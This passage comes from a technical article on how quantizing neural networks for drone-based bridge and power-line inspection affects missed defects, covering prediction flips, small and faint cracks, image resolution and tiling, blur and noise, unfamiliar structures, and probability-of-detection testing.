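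The developer should also record which processor did the work and how long each image took, since a sudden slowdown of many times suggests a fallback to the CPU. The developer can store the results compactly by hashing them, as Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra did. A hash is a short code that changes if even one byte of the output changes. In Shin's test of power-of-two scales, 30 repeated runs gave identical results, so a new hash on the same aircraft would mean that the software, the settings or the hardware had changed. An operator could check for this by rerunning the photographs after each software update and before each round of inspections.

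## Wrong answers that an average score hides

A compressed network and its original usually disagree on some images, and researchers call each disagreement a flip. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the term for compressed language models. A flip is harmful when a right answer becomes wrong and helpful when a wrong answer becomes right. If the network has more than two classes, a wrong answer can also change into another wrong answer, which leaves accuracy as it was. Accuracy therefore reflects only the difference between harmful and helpful flips:

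change in accuracy = (helpful flips − harmful flips) / number of images.

If compression turns 50 correct answers wrong and 50 wrong answers correct in a set of 1,000 images, accuracy stays the same. Two processors running the same INT8 file can also have equal accuracy while disagreeing on individual images.

### Equal accuracy, twice as many misses

Suppose a drone takes 10,000 frames, of which 100 show a defect, and a developer runs both versions of a network on them (the numbers are invented):

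| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, of 100 | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 clean frames | 495 | 485 |
| Wrong answers | 505 | 505 |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| F1 score | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The compressed network misses 10 more defects than the original and raises 10 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy is the same. The two versions disagree on at least 20 frames. Each makes 505 errors, so if they never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 1,010 frames, a tenth of the flight, with no change in accuracy.

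The developer can detect the problem by counting flips separately for frames with and without a defect. For example, the defect frames might contain 10 harmful flips and no helpful ones. If each flip were equally likely to be harmful or helpful, the chance that all 10 were harmful would be 1 in 1,024.

A balanced test set, with as many defects as clean frames, would also have revealed the loss. With the same error rates on 5,000 frames of each kind, the original would miss 500 defects and raise 250 false alarms, for an accuracy of 92.5%. The compressed network would miss 1,000 and raise about 245, for 87.6%. However, a balanced set greatly understates the burden of false alarms in the field. On that set, 95% of the original's reports would be correct, compared with 15% on the flight.

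Real crack photographs show a similar gap between accuracy and F1. *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (2026) reports tests of three small classifiers on bridge-deck photographs, with one cracked image for every 5.7 clean ones. All three were more than 90% accurate, compared with 85% for a program that never reported a crack, but the best F1 score was only 0.74.

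Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues, who compared networks on power-line photographs, point out that very different errors can produce the same score. A network that misses 20% of defects and raises false alarms on 5% of clean images scores 87.5%, and so does one that misses 5% of defects and raises false alarms on 20% of clean images.

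The share of defective parts in a test set also affects which network looks better. Zhang and colleagues compared a small vision-language model that called 70% of normal parts defective with a larger one that missed 63% of defective parts. In their test set, where 38% of the parts are defective, the small model is the better choice once a miss costs 1.8 times as much as a false alarm, assuming that parts the models declined to judge cost nothing. At a defect rate of 1%, which is closer to the rate on a real line, a miss would have to cost about 109 times as much as a false alarm.

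One way to avoid the trade-off is to put recall first. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026), which deals with factory components, counts fewer false alarms as an improvement only if recall stays high. By that rule, the compressed network in the example is worse.

### How often flips cancel

The best counts of flips come from language models. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, compressed a model that chooses the better of two written answers to 4 bits. This changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions (3.99%), 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline. The typical share of questions on which the result changed was about five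 times the typical change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical, the models got different questions right.

Image classifiers can show the same pattern. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) compared a plant-health classifier with a smaller 8-bit one on 16,363 photographs. Accuracy fell only from 98.51% to 98.46%, but 240 answers changed. Of these, 105 went from right to wrong, 97 from wrong to right, and 38 from one wrong class to another. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, two different neural networks for power-line inspection had nearly equal scores but disagreed on 48 of 2,021 photographs, and each was right on 24. Neither was a compressed copy of the other, so this result shows only that errors can also cancel out on inspection images.

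When the original network makes few errors, the average score can hide only a few new ones. The 2-bit crack classifier that Tong and colleagues flew on a drone got 297 of 300 test images right, one fewer than the original network. The original made only two errors, so compression can have corrected at most two answers and introduced at most three new errors.

For inspection, the more dangerous case is when gains in one class cancel out losses in the other, as in the 10,000 frames. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, found what looks like a real example in mammograms. They took four classifiers that label breast lesions as malignant or benign and converted them to INT8 with PTQ. The accuracy of one, Wide ResNet-50, fell only from 69.5% to 68.5%, but its F1 score fell from 0.651 to 0.515.

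Together, the two scores show what happened. If the F1 score refers to malignant lesions, as is usual, then

malignant lesions found / all images = F1 × error rate / (2 × (1 − F1)).

The original network correctly identified malignant lesions in 28% of all images and the INT8 version in 17%, roughly two fifths fewer. A drop in false alarms made up for nearly all of the resulting loss in accuracy. The INT8 score varied widely across three training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

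### Which images flip

Rounding changes an answer only if its error exceeds the gap between the two highest scores, called the margin, so answers with narrow margins should flip first. Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021), in *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, confirmed this on image classifiers by keeping the activations at 8 bits and gradually reducing the weights from 8 bits to 4. Mostly low-confidence answers changed at first, and high-confidence answers began to change only as the weights became coarser.

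This also helps explain why accuracy is so stable. Low-confidence answers are often wrong already, and changing a wrong answer cannot reduce accuracy. Xia and colleagues point out that an overconfident network may therefore lose less accuracy under quantization, so training a network to give confidence scores that better match its accuracy could make it lose more.

Shewale and colleagues express the margin account as a formula. Let m be the original margin and σ the standard deviation of the shifts caused by rounding. If the shifts follow a normal distribution centered on zero, then

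probability of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer with no margin flips half the time, one with a margin of σ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ flips 2% of the time. In 30 tests on models that give each text a single score, at least 89% of the flips had margins below 2σ. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in every one of those tests, and for another kind of language model it sometimes underestimated them badly. A crack classifier also decides by the difference between two scores, so the account should hold roughly there too.

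The number of flips also depends on how many answers have margins near zero. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, shows that the flip rate is approximately half the average shift multiplied by the density of margins near zero. If 5% of a drone's frames fall within each unit of margin near zero and rounding shifts the margin by 0.3 on average, about 0.05 × 0.3 / 2, or 0.75%, of the frames would flip. A network with twice as many close decisions would have about twice as many flips from the same rounding error.

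Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers have narrower margins than right ones. In one of their tests, compressing a language model with 70 billion parameters to 4 bits changed 13.2% of its wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. In a network with two classes, every changed wrong answer becomes right. A two-class network with accuracy A therefore keeps the same accuracy only if its wrong answers change A / (1 − A) times as often as its right ones, or about 19 times as often at 94.95% accuracy. In the 10,000 frames, 10 of the 505 wrong answers became right (2%) and 10 of the 9,495 right answers became wrong (0.1%).

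The mammography results show that flips can be more harmful than this. Kotla and Gomez measured how much each image's output changed, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical outputs and about 0.72 when an answer goes from 70% malignant to 70% benign. On images with a similarity below 0.8, the original ResNet-50 was right 70% of the time, close to its 73% on the whole test set, while the INT8 version was right only 31% of the time. These images were therefore not especially difficult for the original network, and most of the changes were harmful. Two of the other three networks gave similar results, but for Wide ResNet-50 harmful and helpful changes were closer to balanced.

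A compressed network can also give the same answer based on different evidence. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) mapped which parts of an image most influenced five classifiers before and after they quantized the weights to 8 bits. For DenseNet161, the most influential fifth of the image overlapped with the original's at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.80. For EfficientNet-B0, whose accuracy remained competitive, the IoU was 0.14, close to the 0.11 expected if each fifth were chosen at random. A second mapping method gave 0.47 for the same network, so the measured change depends on the method. In a bridge inspection, a compressed network could still label a photograph "crack" but rely on a shadow next to the crack, and the label might then change in different light.

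### Rare and difficult images

In an early study of which images compression affects most, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of a classifier without pruning and 30 more at each level of pruning. They picked out the ImageNet photographs on which the most common answer differed between the pruned and unpruned groups. Unpruned networks got only 40% of these photographs right, compared with 77% of the whole test set.

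The researchers also asked 85 people to describe a sample of the photographs. About 44% of the affected photographs required the viewer to tell similar classes apart, such as a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Affected photographs were also more likely to have a wrong or inadequate label. Blur and similar faults were about equally common in both groups.

| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Photographs affected, of 50,000 |
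|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| FP16 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| INT8 | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization harms classes less unevenly than heavy pruning does, and the table supports this for pruning of 50% or more. But 30% pruning gave the same accuracy as INT8 quantization and affected fewer classes.

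The evidence against INT8 is also weaker than it looks. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance. FP16, which barely changes a network's numbers, affected 58, so most of those probably appeared by chance. INT8 affected about twice as many classes, which suggests a real but modest effect. It affected hardly more photographs than FP16.

Ahmed and Abbas found a similar concentration of losses in 2026. The 29 plant classes with fewer than 200 training images lost an average of 2.6 to 2.8 points of F1, while the groups of classes with more images changed by no more than about 0.2 points. Nearly all of the loss came from replacing the large network with a smaller one. Converting the small network to INT8 changed only 0.05% of its answers, about eight photographs, and lowered the average F1 score across classes by 0.02 points.

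Quantization could still harm rare classes in other networks. *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling* (2026) points out that software usually sets quantization ranges from overall statistics, which the common classes dominate. It adds that few studies have examined how low-bit quantization affects rare classes.

### Are defects at special risk?

Defects are usually rare, and many are small or faint, so compression may harm them more than it harms an average image. The argument has four steps:

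1. A small or faint defect produces weak activations, so a network finds it less reliably even before compression.
2. When the network does find it, the score for "crack" is only slightly higher than the score for "clean".
3. Rounding errors are large compared with weak activations, so they distort the response to a faint defect more.
4. More of these answers flip, and the number of missed defects rises.

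Factory inspections support the claim that small defects are harder to find. In *Defect Detection in Photolithographic Patterns Using Deep Learning Models* (2025), an uncompressed YOLOv8 detector found about 68% of the chip defects no larger than half the width of a circuit line. In *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025), the system missed 6 of 96 defective samples, mostly because the damage was very subtle or close to the edge. The comparable evidence from aerial images is about detecting people. The INT8 detector in *Moving Like a Human* found 80% of people 32 to 72 pixels tall, but only 59% of those 12 to 20 pixels tall.

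Faint defects plausibly produce narrow margins, but this is an inference, and a network trained on many hairline cracks might classify them with wide margins. A developer could test the link by plotting the margin against the measured width of each crack.

There is good evidence that compression costs small objects a larger share of their score, but it comes from images without defects. Le, Szczepanski and Poreba (2026), in *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers*, built detectors that compute everything in integers, a harsher conversion than ordinary INT8. They tested them on VisDrone, a set of aerial photographs crowded with small objects. The version that lost the least had the following average precision:

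| Object size | FP32 | PTQ | QAT | Share lost with PTQ | Share lost with QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.7 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 29% | 14% |
| Medium | 27.2 | 21.5 | 25.0 | 21% | 8% |
| Large | 47.3 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 14% | 8% |

PTQ lowered the score for large objects the most, by 6.5 points against 2.2 for small ones, but small objects lost a bigger share of their score because they started so low. In the other two versions, PTQ removed 52% and 65% of the score for small objects. The transformer-based detector that Shin tested on everyday photographs also lost far more on small objects than overall. A crack can be thousands of pixels long and only one or two pixels wide. These tests would class it as a large object, so their results may not predict how well a compressed network finds it.

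The least certain point is whether the extra flips add misses, because rounding can also recover a defect that the original network only just missed. If rounding errors go both ways equally, and as many defects score just below the decision threshold as just above it, the gains and losses cancel. Misses increase if more defects score just above the threshold, or if rounding mostly lowers the scores, as can happen when weak activations all round down to zero.

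In tests on photographs of concrete, PTQ made the large YOLOv8 crack detector miss more cracks. It made two of the microcontroller classifiers miss slightly fewer but raise many more false alarms, apparently because rounding pushed their scores toward "crack". Since the effect of compression on misses varies between networks, a developer has to count them for each one.

### Why a miss is harder to notice than a false alarm

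An inspector sees every false alarm, but nobody looks at the images that the network reported clean, so nobody complains about a miss. In the 10,000 frames, the original network sends the inspector 585 reports and the compressed network sends 565. The compressed network would seem slightly better to the inspector, because it sends 20 fewer images to check.

Checking a few of the frames labelled clean would not reveal the difference. The compressed network labels 9,435 frames clean, but 20 of them show a defect. An inspector who opened 300 of these frames at random would have about an even chance of finding no defect. The inspector would need to open about 1,300 frames for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and many more to tell 20 misses from 10.

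A compressed network can also be wrong with high confidence. Ahmed and Abbas's compressed classifier made 252 errors, 82 of them with a confidence above 95%. If an onboard network made such an error on a cracked surface, the misclassification would be silent, because no error message or low confidence score would prompt anyone to check it.

Some misses may also go uncounted in testing. In the laser-sensor study, most of the apparent false alarms were real defects in images that human inspectors had labeled as good. The researchers found these labeling mistakes because the system had flagged the images. If both the inspectors and the network missed a defect, the image would count as a correct answer, and measured recall would be too high. Reviewing false alarms also gives developers corrected labels for the next round of training, but images with unnoticed misses stay mislabeled.

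If the drone saves every frame, an engineer can find some of the missed defects after landing by running the original network on the frames and checking each one where its answer differs from the compressed network's.

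## Distance, blur, input size and unfamiliar structures

Running the original network on the saved frames can recover only the defects that compression caused the drone to miss. If the camera was too far from the concrete, or the software shrank the frame too much, both versions of the network will probably miss the same crack.

### How many pixels a crack covers

Image resolution, the number of pixels that cover one millimetre of the structure's surface, depends on the camera and its distance. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, give the formula

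r = 1 / (θ × d),

where r is the resolution in pixels per millimetre, θ is the angle that one pixel covers, in radians, and d is the distance in millimetres. The product θ × d is the width of surface that one pixel covers. With θ = 0.000125 at a distance of 3 m, a pixel covers 0.000125 × 3,000 = 0.375 mm. A crack 0.3 mm wide is then 0.8 pixel wide, and at 6 m it is 0.4 pixel wide.

The formula assumes that the camera faces the surface squarely. If the surface is tilted by 60 degrees, each pixel covers twice as much of it in one direction. Resolution can therefore vary along a single crack, and Kompanets and colleagues use the average.

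A crack narrower than a pixel can still show up because it darkens the pixel. Suppose clean concrete has a brightness of 150 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the inside of a crack has a brightness of 50. If the crack covers 80% of a pixel's width, the pixel's brightness is 150 − 0.8 × (150 − 50) = 70, which stands out clearly from the surrounding concrete.

Most detectors, however, don't process the photograph at full size. A common input is 640 pixels wide, so the software shrinks a 4,000-pixel-wide photograph by a factor of 6.25. Each pixel then covers 2.3 mm of concrete, and the crack is only about 0.13 pixels wide. The crack's pixels now have a brightness of 137, compared with 150 for clean concrete, and stains or surface texture can cause larger differences.

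### Cracks seen from 15, 35 and 40 feet

In the Iowa pilot project, the Institute for Transportation tested how well people, rather than a network, could see hairline cracks in drone images. The team measured 39 cracks, averaging 0.28 mm wide, on the new bridge deck and looked for them in the maps stitched from the photographs. Four reviewers who had never visited the bridge rated how hard each crack was to see, as did the drone team. The team repeated the test with nine cracks on an older deck with grooves cut into the concrete.

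| Deck | Flight height | Surface covered by one pixel | Cracks visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, no grooves | 15 ft (4.6 m) | 0.66–0.88 mm | 36 of 39 |
| New, no grooves | 35 ft (10.7 m) | 1.67 mm | 4 of 31 |
| Grooved | 15 ft (4.6 m) | 0.85 mm | 5 of 9 |
| Grooved | 40 ft (12.2 m) | 2.02 mm | 0 of 9 |

(The text of the report says that six cracks were visible on the grooved deck, but the individual ratings give five.)

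From 15 feet, the average crack on the new deck was about a third of a pixel wide, and the reviewers could easily see 30 of the 39 cracks. From 35 feet, the average crack was about a sixth of a pixel wide, and nearly all the cracks disappeared. The crack in the shrunken photograph is even narrower, at 0.13 pixel. A network may do better or worse than people, but it probably won't find many cracks that thin.

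The 36 of 39 figure is also generous because the team had marked the cracks with spray paint and chalk, so the reviewers knew roughly where to look. Nobody measured how often they would report a crack that was not there.

Resolution alone did not make cracks visible on the grooved deck. The cracks there were wider, from 0.35 to 0.75 mm, but the reviewers missed about half of them from 15 feet. Cracks parallel to the grooves were the hardest to tell apart from them. The only two cracks that were easy to see lay outside the grooved lanes.

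Flying lower takes longer because the area in each photograph shrinks with the square of the distance. On the second day at the new bridge, the team needed 3,362 photographs and 110 minutes at 15 feet, compared with 529 photographs and 35 minutes at 35 feet. The drone could not fly automatically below 40 feet, so a pilot had to steer it by hand. The team suggests flying higher with a 60 to 100 megapixel camera, which would reduce θ instead of d.

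### Input size and tiling

Developers keep the network's input small because computation grows with the number of pixels. Doubling both the width and the height quadruples the computation and the memory needed for intermediate results. Halving the image width reduced the power-line hardware detector's accuracy more than quantization did.

A test that compares the FP32 and INT8 versions normally does not measure the accuracy lost to resizing, because both versions receive the same shrunken image. A detector could lose nothing to quantization and still miss every crack that disappeared when the software resized the photograph. To measure the total loss from moving the analysis on board, a developer has to compare the drone's detections with what an engineer, or a network with a larger input, finds in the full-size photograph.

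The usual remedy is tiling, in which the software cuts the photograph into pieces of the network's input size, runs the network on each and merges the results. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels needs 7 columns and 5 rows of 640-pixel tiles, so the network has to run 35 times. Spaced evenly, these tiles overlap by 50 to 80 pixels, which helps when a defect lies on a boundary. An overlap of at least 128 pixels would take 48 tiles.

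Rey and colleagues ran a YOLOv8 nano detector on a Jetson Orin Nano at 44.9 frames a second in INT8 and 40 in FP16. If each tile takes as long as one frame, a tiled photograph takes about 0.8 s in INT8 and 0.9 s in FP16, compared with about 0.02 s for one shrunken photograph. Quantization can therefore recover only a small part of the time that tiling adds. The larger detector of Farahani and colleagues, at 0.14 s per frame, would need almost 5 s for a tiled photograph.

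Tiling also gives the network more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly reports a defect on 1% of clean tiles, and errors on different tiles are independent, about 30% of clean photographs (1 − 0.99³⁵) will contain at least one false alarm.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Insulator Defect Detection in High-Resolution UAV Imagery via System-Level Co-Design*, tested tiling on drone photographs of broken and dirty insulators. The photographs ranged from 3,648 × 5,472 to 6,000 × 8,000 pixels. Compared with shrinking the whole photograph to 640 pixels, tiling raised the mAP@50 of four small YOLO detectors by 4.3 to 6.9 points. YOLO11, for example, rose from 79.1 to 84.8. The true gain may be smaller, because a YOLO11 trained and run on whole photographs scored 83.9 in another experiment in the paper, and the paper does not explain the difference.

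The same paper lists 6.3 billion operations for YOLO11 both with and without tiling because it counts only one run of the network. Tiling requires one run per tile, and even the smallest of these photographs needs 54 tiles, so tiling takes at least 54 times as many operations.

To avoid most of this work, Zhu and colleagues first run a small detector on the shrunken photograph to find regions that may contain insulators or defects. The main detector then runs only on tiles within those regions. Combined with a better choice of training tiles, this raised YOLO11's score to 86.3, slightly above the 84.8 from tiling everything. They did not time the method on a drone's computer.

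The main detector never examines a region that the small detector misses. This risk is acceptable for insulators, which are large enough to recognize in a shrunken photograph. A hairline crack in a bare concrete wall has no larger object around it to guide the search, so a bridge drone might have to examine every tile of the photograph.

A developer also has to train the network on the kind of image it will process in flight. When Zhu and colleagues trained YOLO11 on tiles and ran it on whole shrunken photographs, its mAP@50 fell from 83.9 to 72.7, a larger loss than most of those measured for quantization on inspection images. The sample images for range calibration should presumably be tiles too.

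### Blur, noise and compressed images

A drone's motion also blurs the image. At 0.9 m/s, the speed limit that the Iowa pilots set, the camera moves 1.8 mm during an exposure of 1/500 s. At 0.375 mm per pixel, that is nearly 5 pixels, enough to make a crack that runs across the flight path look much fainter, though a crack parallel to the path suffers much less. Keeping the blur below one pixel would take an exposure of about 1/2,400 s. Shorter exposures collect less light, so the camera has to amplify the signal, which adds noise, especially in the shade under a bridge. Gusts of wind also move the drone and add to the blur.

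Karimov and colleagues measured the combined effect of quantization and poor image quality on object detection. They ran five sizes of the YOLO12 detector, from nano to extra-large, on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset in FP32, FP16 and INT8. They then added noise, blur, low contrast or heavy JPEG compression to the photographs and ran the detectors again. For a final set, they applied one of these faults at random to half of the images. They ran all the tests on a desktop graphics card.

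On clean images, INT8 lowered mAP@50:95 by 2.7 to 7.2 points, which the paper summarizes as 3 to 7%. The nano detector lost the most, almost a fifth of its score. FP16 reduced scores by at most 0.04 points. The table shows three of the five detectors, and its scores for degraded images are calculated from the published percentage losses.

| Images | Nano, FP32 | Nano, INT8 | Medium, FP32 | Medium, INT8 | Extra-large, FP32 | Extra-large, INT8 |
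|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.5 | 33.3 | 52.3 | 48.5 | 55.1 | 52.0 |
| Medium blur | 35.2 | 28.9 | 45.8 | 43.2 | 48.6 | 44.2 |
| Low noise | 30.6 | 23.5 | 45.3 | 40.2 | 49.0 | 45.5 |
| Medium noise | 16.5 | 13.1 | 35.7 | 31.0 | 40.1 | 34.0 |

Medium noise lowered the FP32 nano detector's score by 24 points, more than three times the loss from quantization. It removed 59% of the nano detector's score but only 27% of the extra-large one's. The small networks that fit on a drone are therefore the most vulnerable to noise, whatever their number format.

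INT8 made all five detectors more sensitive to noise. Low-level noise reduced scores by 11 to 25% in FP32 and 13 to 29% in INT8. INT8 did not consistently make the detectors more sensitive to blur. Low contrast and JPEG compression reduced most detectors' scores by less than 2%, but this may not carry over to crack inspection, because most objects in COCO are much larger than a hairline crack, which heavy JPEG compression could erase.

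Karimov and colleagues also tried range calibration on 1,000 images, half of them degraded, instead of 1,000 clean ones. This made practically no difference for the nano and small detectors. It increased the medium detector's loss under low noise from 17% to 22% and reduced the large detector's from 18% to 13%.

The extra-large detector appeared to benefit most, largely because losses were measured as percentages. The mixed images lowered its score on clean photographs from 52.0 to 50.3, so the same score on degraded photographs counted as a smaller loss. With either calibration, it scored 45.5 under low noise and 44.2 under medium blur. The mixed images brought a real gain only under medium noise, from 34.0 to 36.2. The effect may be weak because calibration sets only the ends of the activation range, while noise also disturbs activations near zero.

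Two other results are worth checking before anyone copies this setup. FP16 was faster than INT8 for all five detectors, although the paper reports the greatest speedup for INT8. The dynamically quantized versions matched FP32 to four decimal places on clean images, which suggests that the software quantized little or nothing, as happened with one of the crack classifiers.

Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, ran a larger test of 26 networks that count people in crowds. They used 2,432 photographs and applied 23 kinds of fault to them at three levels of severity. On average, blurring the distant part of the scene raised the counting error by 99%, adding noise raised it by 82% and adding shadows raised it by 12%.

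They compared how much the faults raised the error in each format, for every combination of network and data set, and their results for INT8 differ from those of Karimov and colleagues. The increase was smaller in INT8 than in FP32 in 60 of 104 comparisons and larger in 44, a split that could easily be chance. The typical difference from FP32 was 1.9 percentage points for INT8 and 0.04 for FP16. INT8 therefore changes how a network responds to poor images, but does not always make the response worse.

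Several differences between the studies could explain this. A crowd counter's overcounts in one place can cancel its undercounts in another, while a detector's errors do not cancel when it is scored. Hasan and Peng also chose a clipping threshold for each network and kept sensitive parts in floating point, while Karimov and colleagues used TensorRT's default calibration. The extra sensitivity to noise may therefore come from that conversion rather than from 8-bit numbers in general.

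Hasan and Peng also found that the network with the lowest error on clean photographs had the lowest error on degraded ones in only one of the four data sets, so developers of inspection networks should compare candidates on poor images as well as good ones. In the four networks that mark each person's position, the faults reduced recall by 0.052 on average but precision by only 0.013. Poor images mostly made these networks miss people and rarely made them report people who were not there.

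Both studies used artificial faults. Hasan and Peng measured accuracy on a server and used a Jetson Orin NX only to measure speed and energy. Neither study shows how a network would respond to a real photograph that is dark, blurred and noisy at once.

### Structures unlike the training images

A sharp photograph is of limited use if the network has not learned what cracks look like on that kind of surface. In *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (2025), a review that includes new experiments, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained three segmentation networks on a large mixed collection of crack images and tested them on two sets from outside it. One contains ordinary photographs of cracks in materials such as asphalt and concrete. The other contains laser scans of road surfaces, in which brightness represents height and each pixel covers 4 mm.

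For comparison, they also added images from both sets to the training collection and, in a separate experiment, trained each network on one set alone. The scores are pixel-level F1 scores.

| Test images | Network | Trained without such images | Such images added to the training | Trained on such images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | ResUNet | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.833 |
| | DeepCrack | 0.514 | 0.674 | 0.812 |
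| | CrackSAM | 0.644 | 0.816 | 0.850 |
| Laser scans | ResUNet | 0.375 | 0.767 | 0.795 |
| | DeepCrack | 0.270 | 0.686 | 0.758 |
| | CrackSAM | 0.392 | 0.711 | 0.711 |

On photographs, the networks that had not trained on such images scored 21 to 30 points lower than networks trained only on them. On laser scans, the gap was 32 to 49 points, but both the sensor and the surface were new. The gap on photographs is therefore the better guide to what happens when a drone with the same camera moves to another bridge.

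CrackSAM, which builds on a large general-purpose segmentation network, performed best on unfamiliar images. On the photographs, it found 90% of the crack pixels without training on such images and 86% when trained on them alone. However, only 55% of the pixels it marked without this training belonged to a crack, compared with 86% with it. It tended to mark a wide band around each crack, which greatly lowers its F1 score, although an inspector would still find the crack. DeepCrack's losses were more serious because it missed 40% of the crack pixels without training on such photographs, compared with 19% when trained on them.

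Kompanets and colleagues cite a case study with a similar result on real bridges. The DeepCrack network was about 90% accurate on photographs of concrete bridges, but it labeled most surface irregularities as cracks. An inspector would have had to dismiss so many false alarms that the network would have saved little work.

Labeling some photographs of the new structure can recover much of the loss. With a quarter of the available training photographs, ResUNet reached 0.808, close to the 0.833 it reached with all of them. With a quarter of the laser scans, it reached only 0.557, compared with 0.795 with all of them. Training on a wider mixture of images did not fully replace training on images of the new structure. Adding the new images to the mixture never gave a better score than training on them alone.

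Reinman and Choi (2025), in *CERBERUS*, tested a YOLO11 crack detector on simulated structures. They trained it on 861 images, some real and some with cracks drawn by a program, and flew a virtual drone past terracotta and concrete walls. Each of the eight wall scenes had two or three defects. The detector found every crack but also mistook some posters and graffiti for cracks. The same program drew the cracks on the walls and many of those in the training images, so the test was easier than one on a real wall.

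The detector did worse in a simulated underpass with shadows, corners and changing viewing angles. It found many but not all of the cracks, and it often reported seams and shadows as cracks. Reinman and Choi give no recall or precision for either scene, so the size of the loss is unknown. Their results suggest that a detector that finds every crack on a flat wall can still miss some in a more complicated structure.

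### Are the losses larger than those from quantization?

Compression lowered the scores of crack and power-line networks by up to 17 points, and by less than 4 points when developers used QAT. The three crack networks scored 21 to 30 points lower on unfamiliar photographs. The scores are not directly comparable, because some are based on pixels and others on images or boxes, but the difference is large enough to suggest that an unfamiliar bridge usually lowers accuracy more than a careful conversion to INT8.

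These studies measured the two losses separately. None of the networks in Zhang and colleagues' review were quantized, and the quantized crack classifiers on the microcontroller and the drone were tested on images from the same collection or flight as their training images. Adding the two losses to estimate their combined effect would therefore be a guess.

Compression and an unfamiliar structure together could reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. A network is probably less certain on an unfamiliar surface, so more of its answers would have narrow margins and rounding would change more of them. Activation ranges calibrated on the old structure may also fit the new one badly. However, the gap between FP32 and INT8 did not always widen on the degraded photographs. For the nano detector, it shrank from 7.2 points on clean images to 3.4 under medium noise, perhaps because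 the FP32 version had already lost most of the detections that rounding could remove.

A developer could test whether quantization makes a particular network lose more accuracy on an unfamiliar bridge by running the FP32 and INT8 versions on labeled photographs of a familiar bridge and an unfamiliar one. If both versions lose about the same amount of accuracy on the unfamiliar bridge, the network needs training images from it. If INT8 loses much more, new activation ranges may help. The operator could set them from the first flight's photographs, because range calibration needs no labels.

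## Testing whether a system finds defects in the field

Testing on labeled photographs, even from an unfamiliar bridge, covers only the last part of an inspection, because somebody has already reached the defect, held the camera steady and chosen a picture that shows it. In the field, the drone has to do all of that in whatever wind and light there is. Engineers can test the whole system directly by flying it past defects whose positions and sizes they already know and counting how many it reports.

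### The probability of detection curve

Engineers summarize such a test as a probability of detection (PoD) curve, which gives the chance that an inspection method finds a defect of a given size. They can put the curve into a calculation of how much an inspection reduces the risk that a structure fails. An mAP score is no use for that. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect specimens with defects of known size, along with a larger number of sound specimens.
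2. Inspect them all under realistic conditions, and record a hit (1) or a miss (0) for each defect.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the hits and misses.
4. Calculate a confidence band around the curve.

For a crack of length a, the logistic curve is

PoD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × log a))),

where log is the natural logarithm. β₁ determines how quickly detection improves with length, and β₀ shifts the whole curve up or down.

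To choose the two numbers, the software calculates how probable the inspection results would be under each candidate curve. Suppose the inspection missed a 10 mm crack and found a 100 mm one. If a curve gives them detection chances of 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of this result is (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 45%. If a curve gives 0.2 and 0.95, the probability is (1 − 0.2) × 0.95 = 76%, so that curve fits better. With many cracks, the software multiplies all the probabilities and keeps the curve with the largest product.

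Other curves fit nearly as well as the best one, and the 95% band shows how far they spread. Kompanets and colleagues keep every pair of β₀ and β₁ whose log-likelihood (the logarithm of that product) is within 3.0 of the best pair's. They draw the curve for each pair, and the band runs from the lowest to the highest value at each length. Engineers often quote a90, the size at which the best-fitting curve reaches 90%. A stricter figure, a90/95, is the size at which the lower edge of the band reaches 90%.

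A PoD curve does not account for false alarms. A program that reported a crack in every frame would have a perfect curve, so the test must also count false alarms on the sound specimens. The curve also depends on how crack size is measured. Fatigue cracks in steel, which grow under repeated loading, are usually measured by length. Width is probably the better measure for hairline cracks in concrete, because it determines whether a crack remains visible when the software shrinks the photograph.

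### How many defects the test needs

Suppose an owner wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a system finds at least 90% of defects of a certain size. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance of finding 29 out of 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or 0.047. This is below the 0.05 limit for 95% confidence, so the owner can make the claim if the system finds all 29. Finding 28 out of 28 would not be enough, because the chance of that is 0.052.

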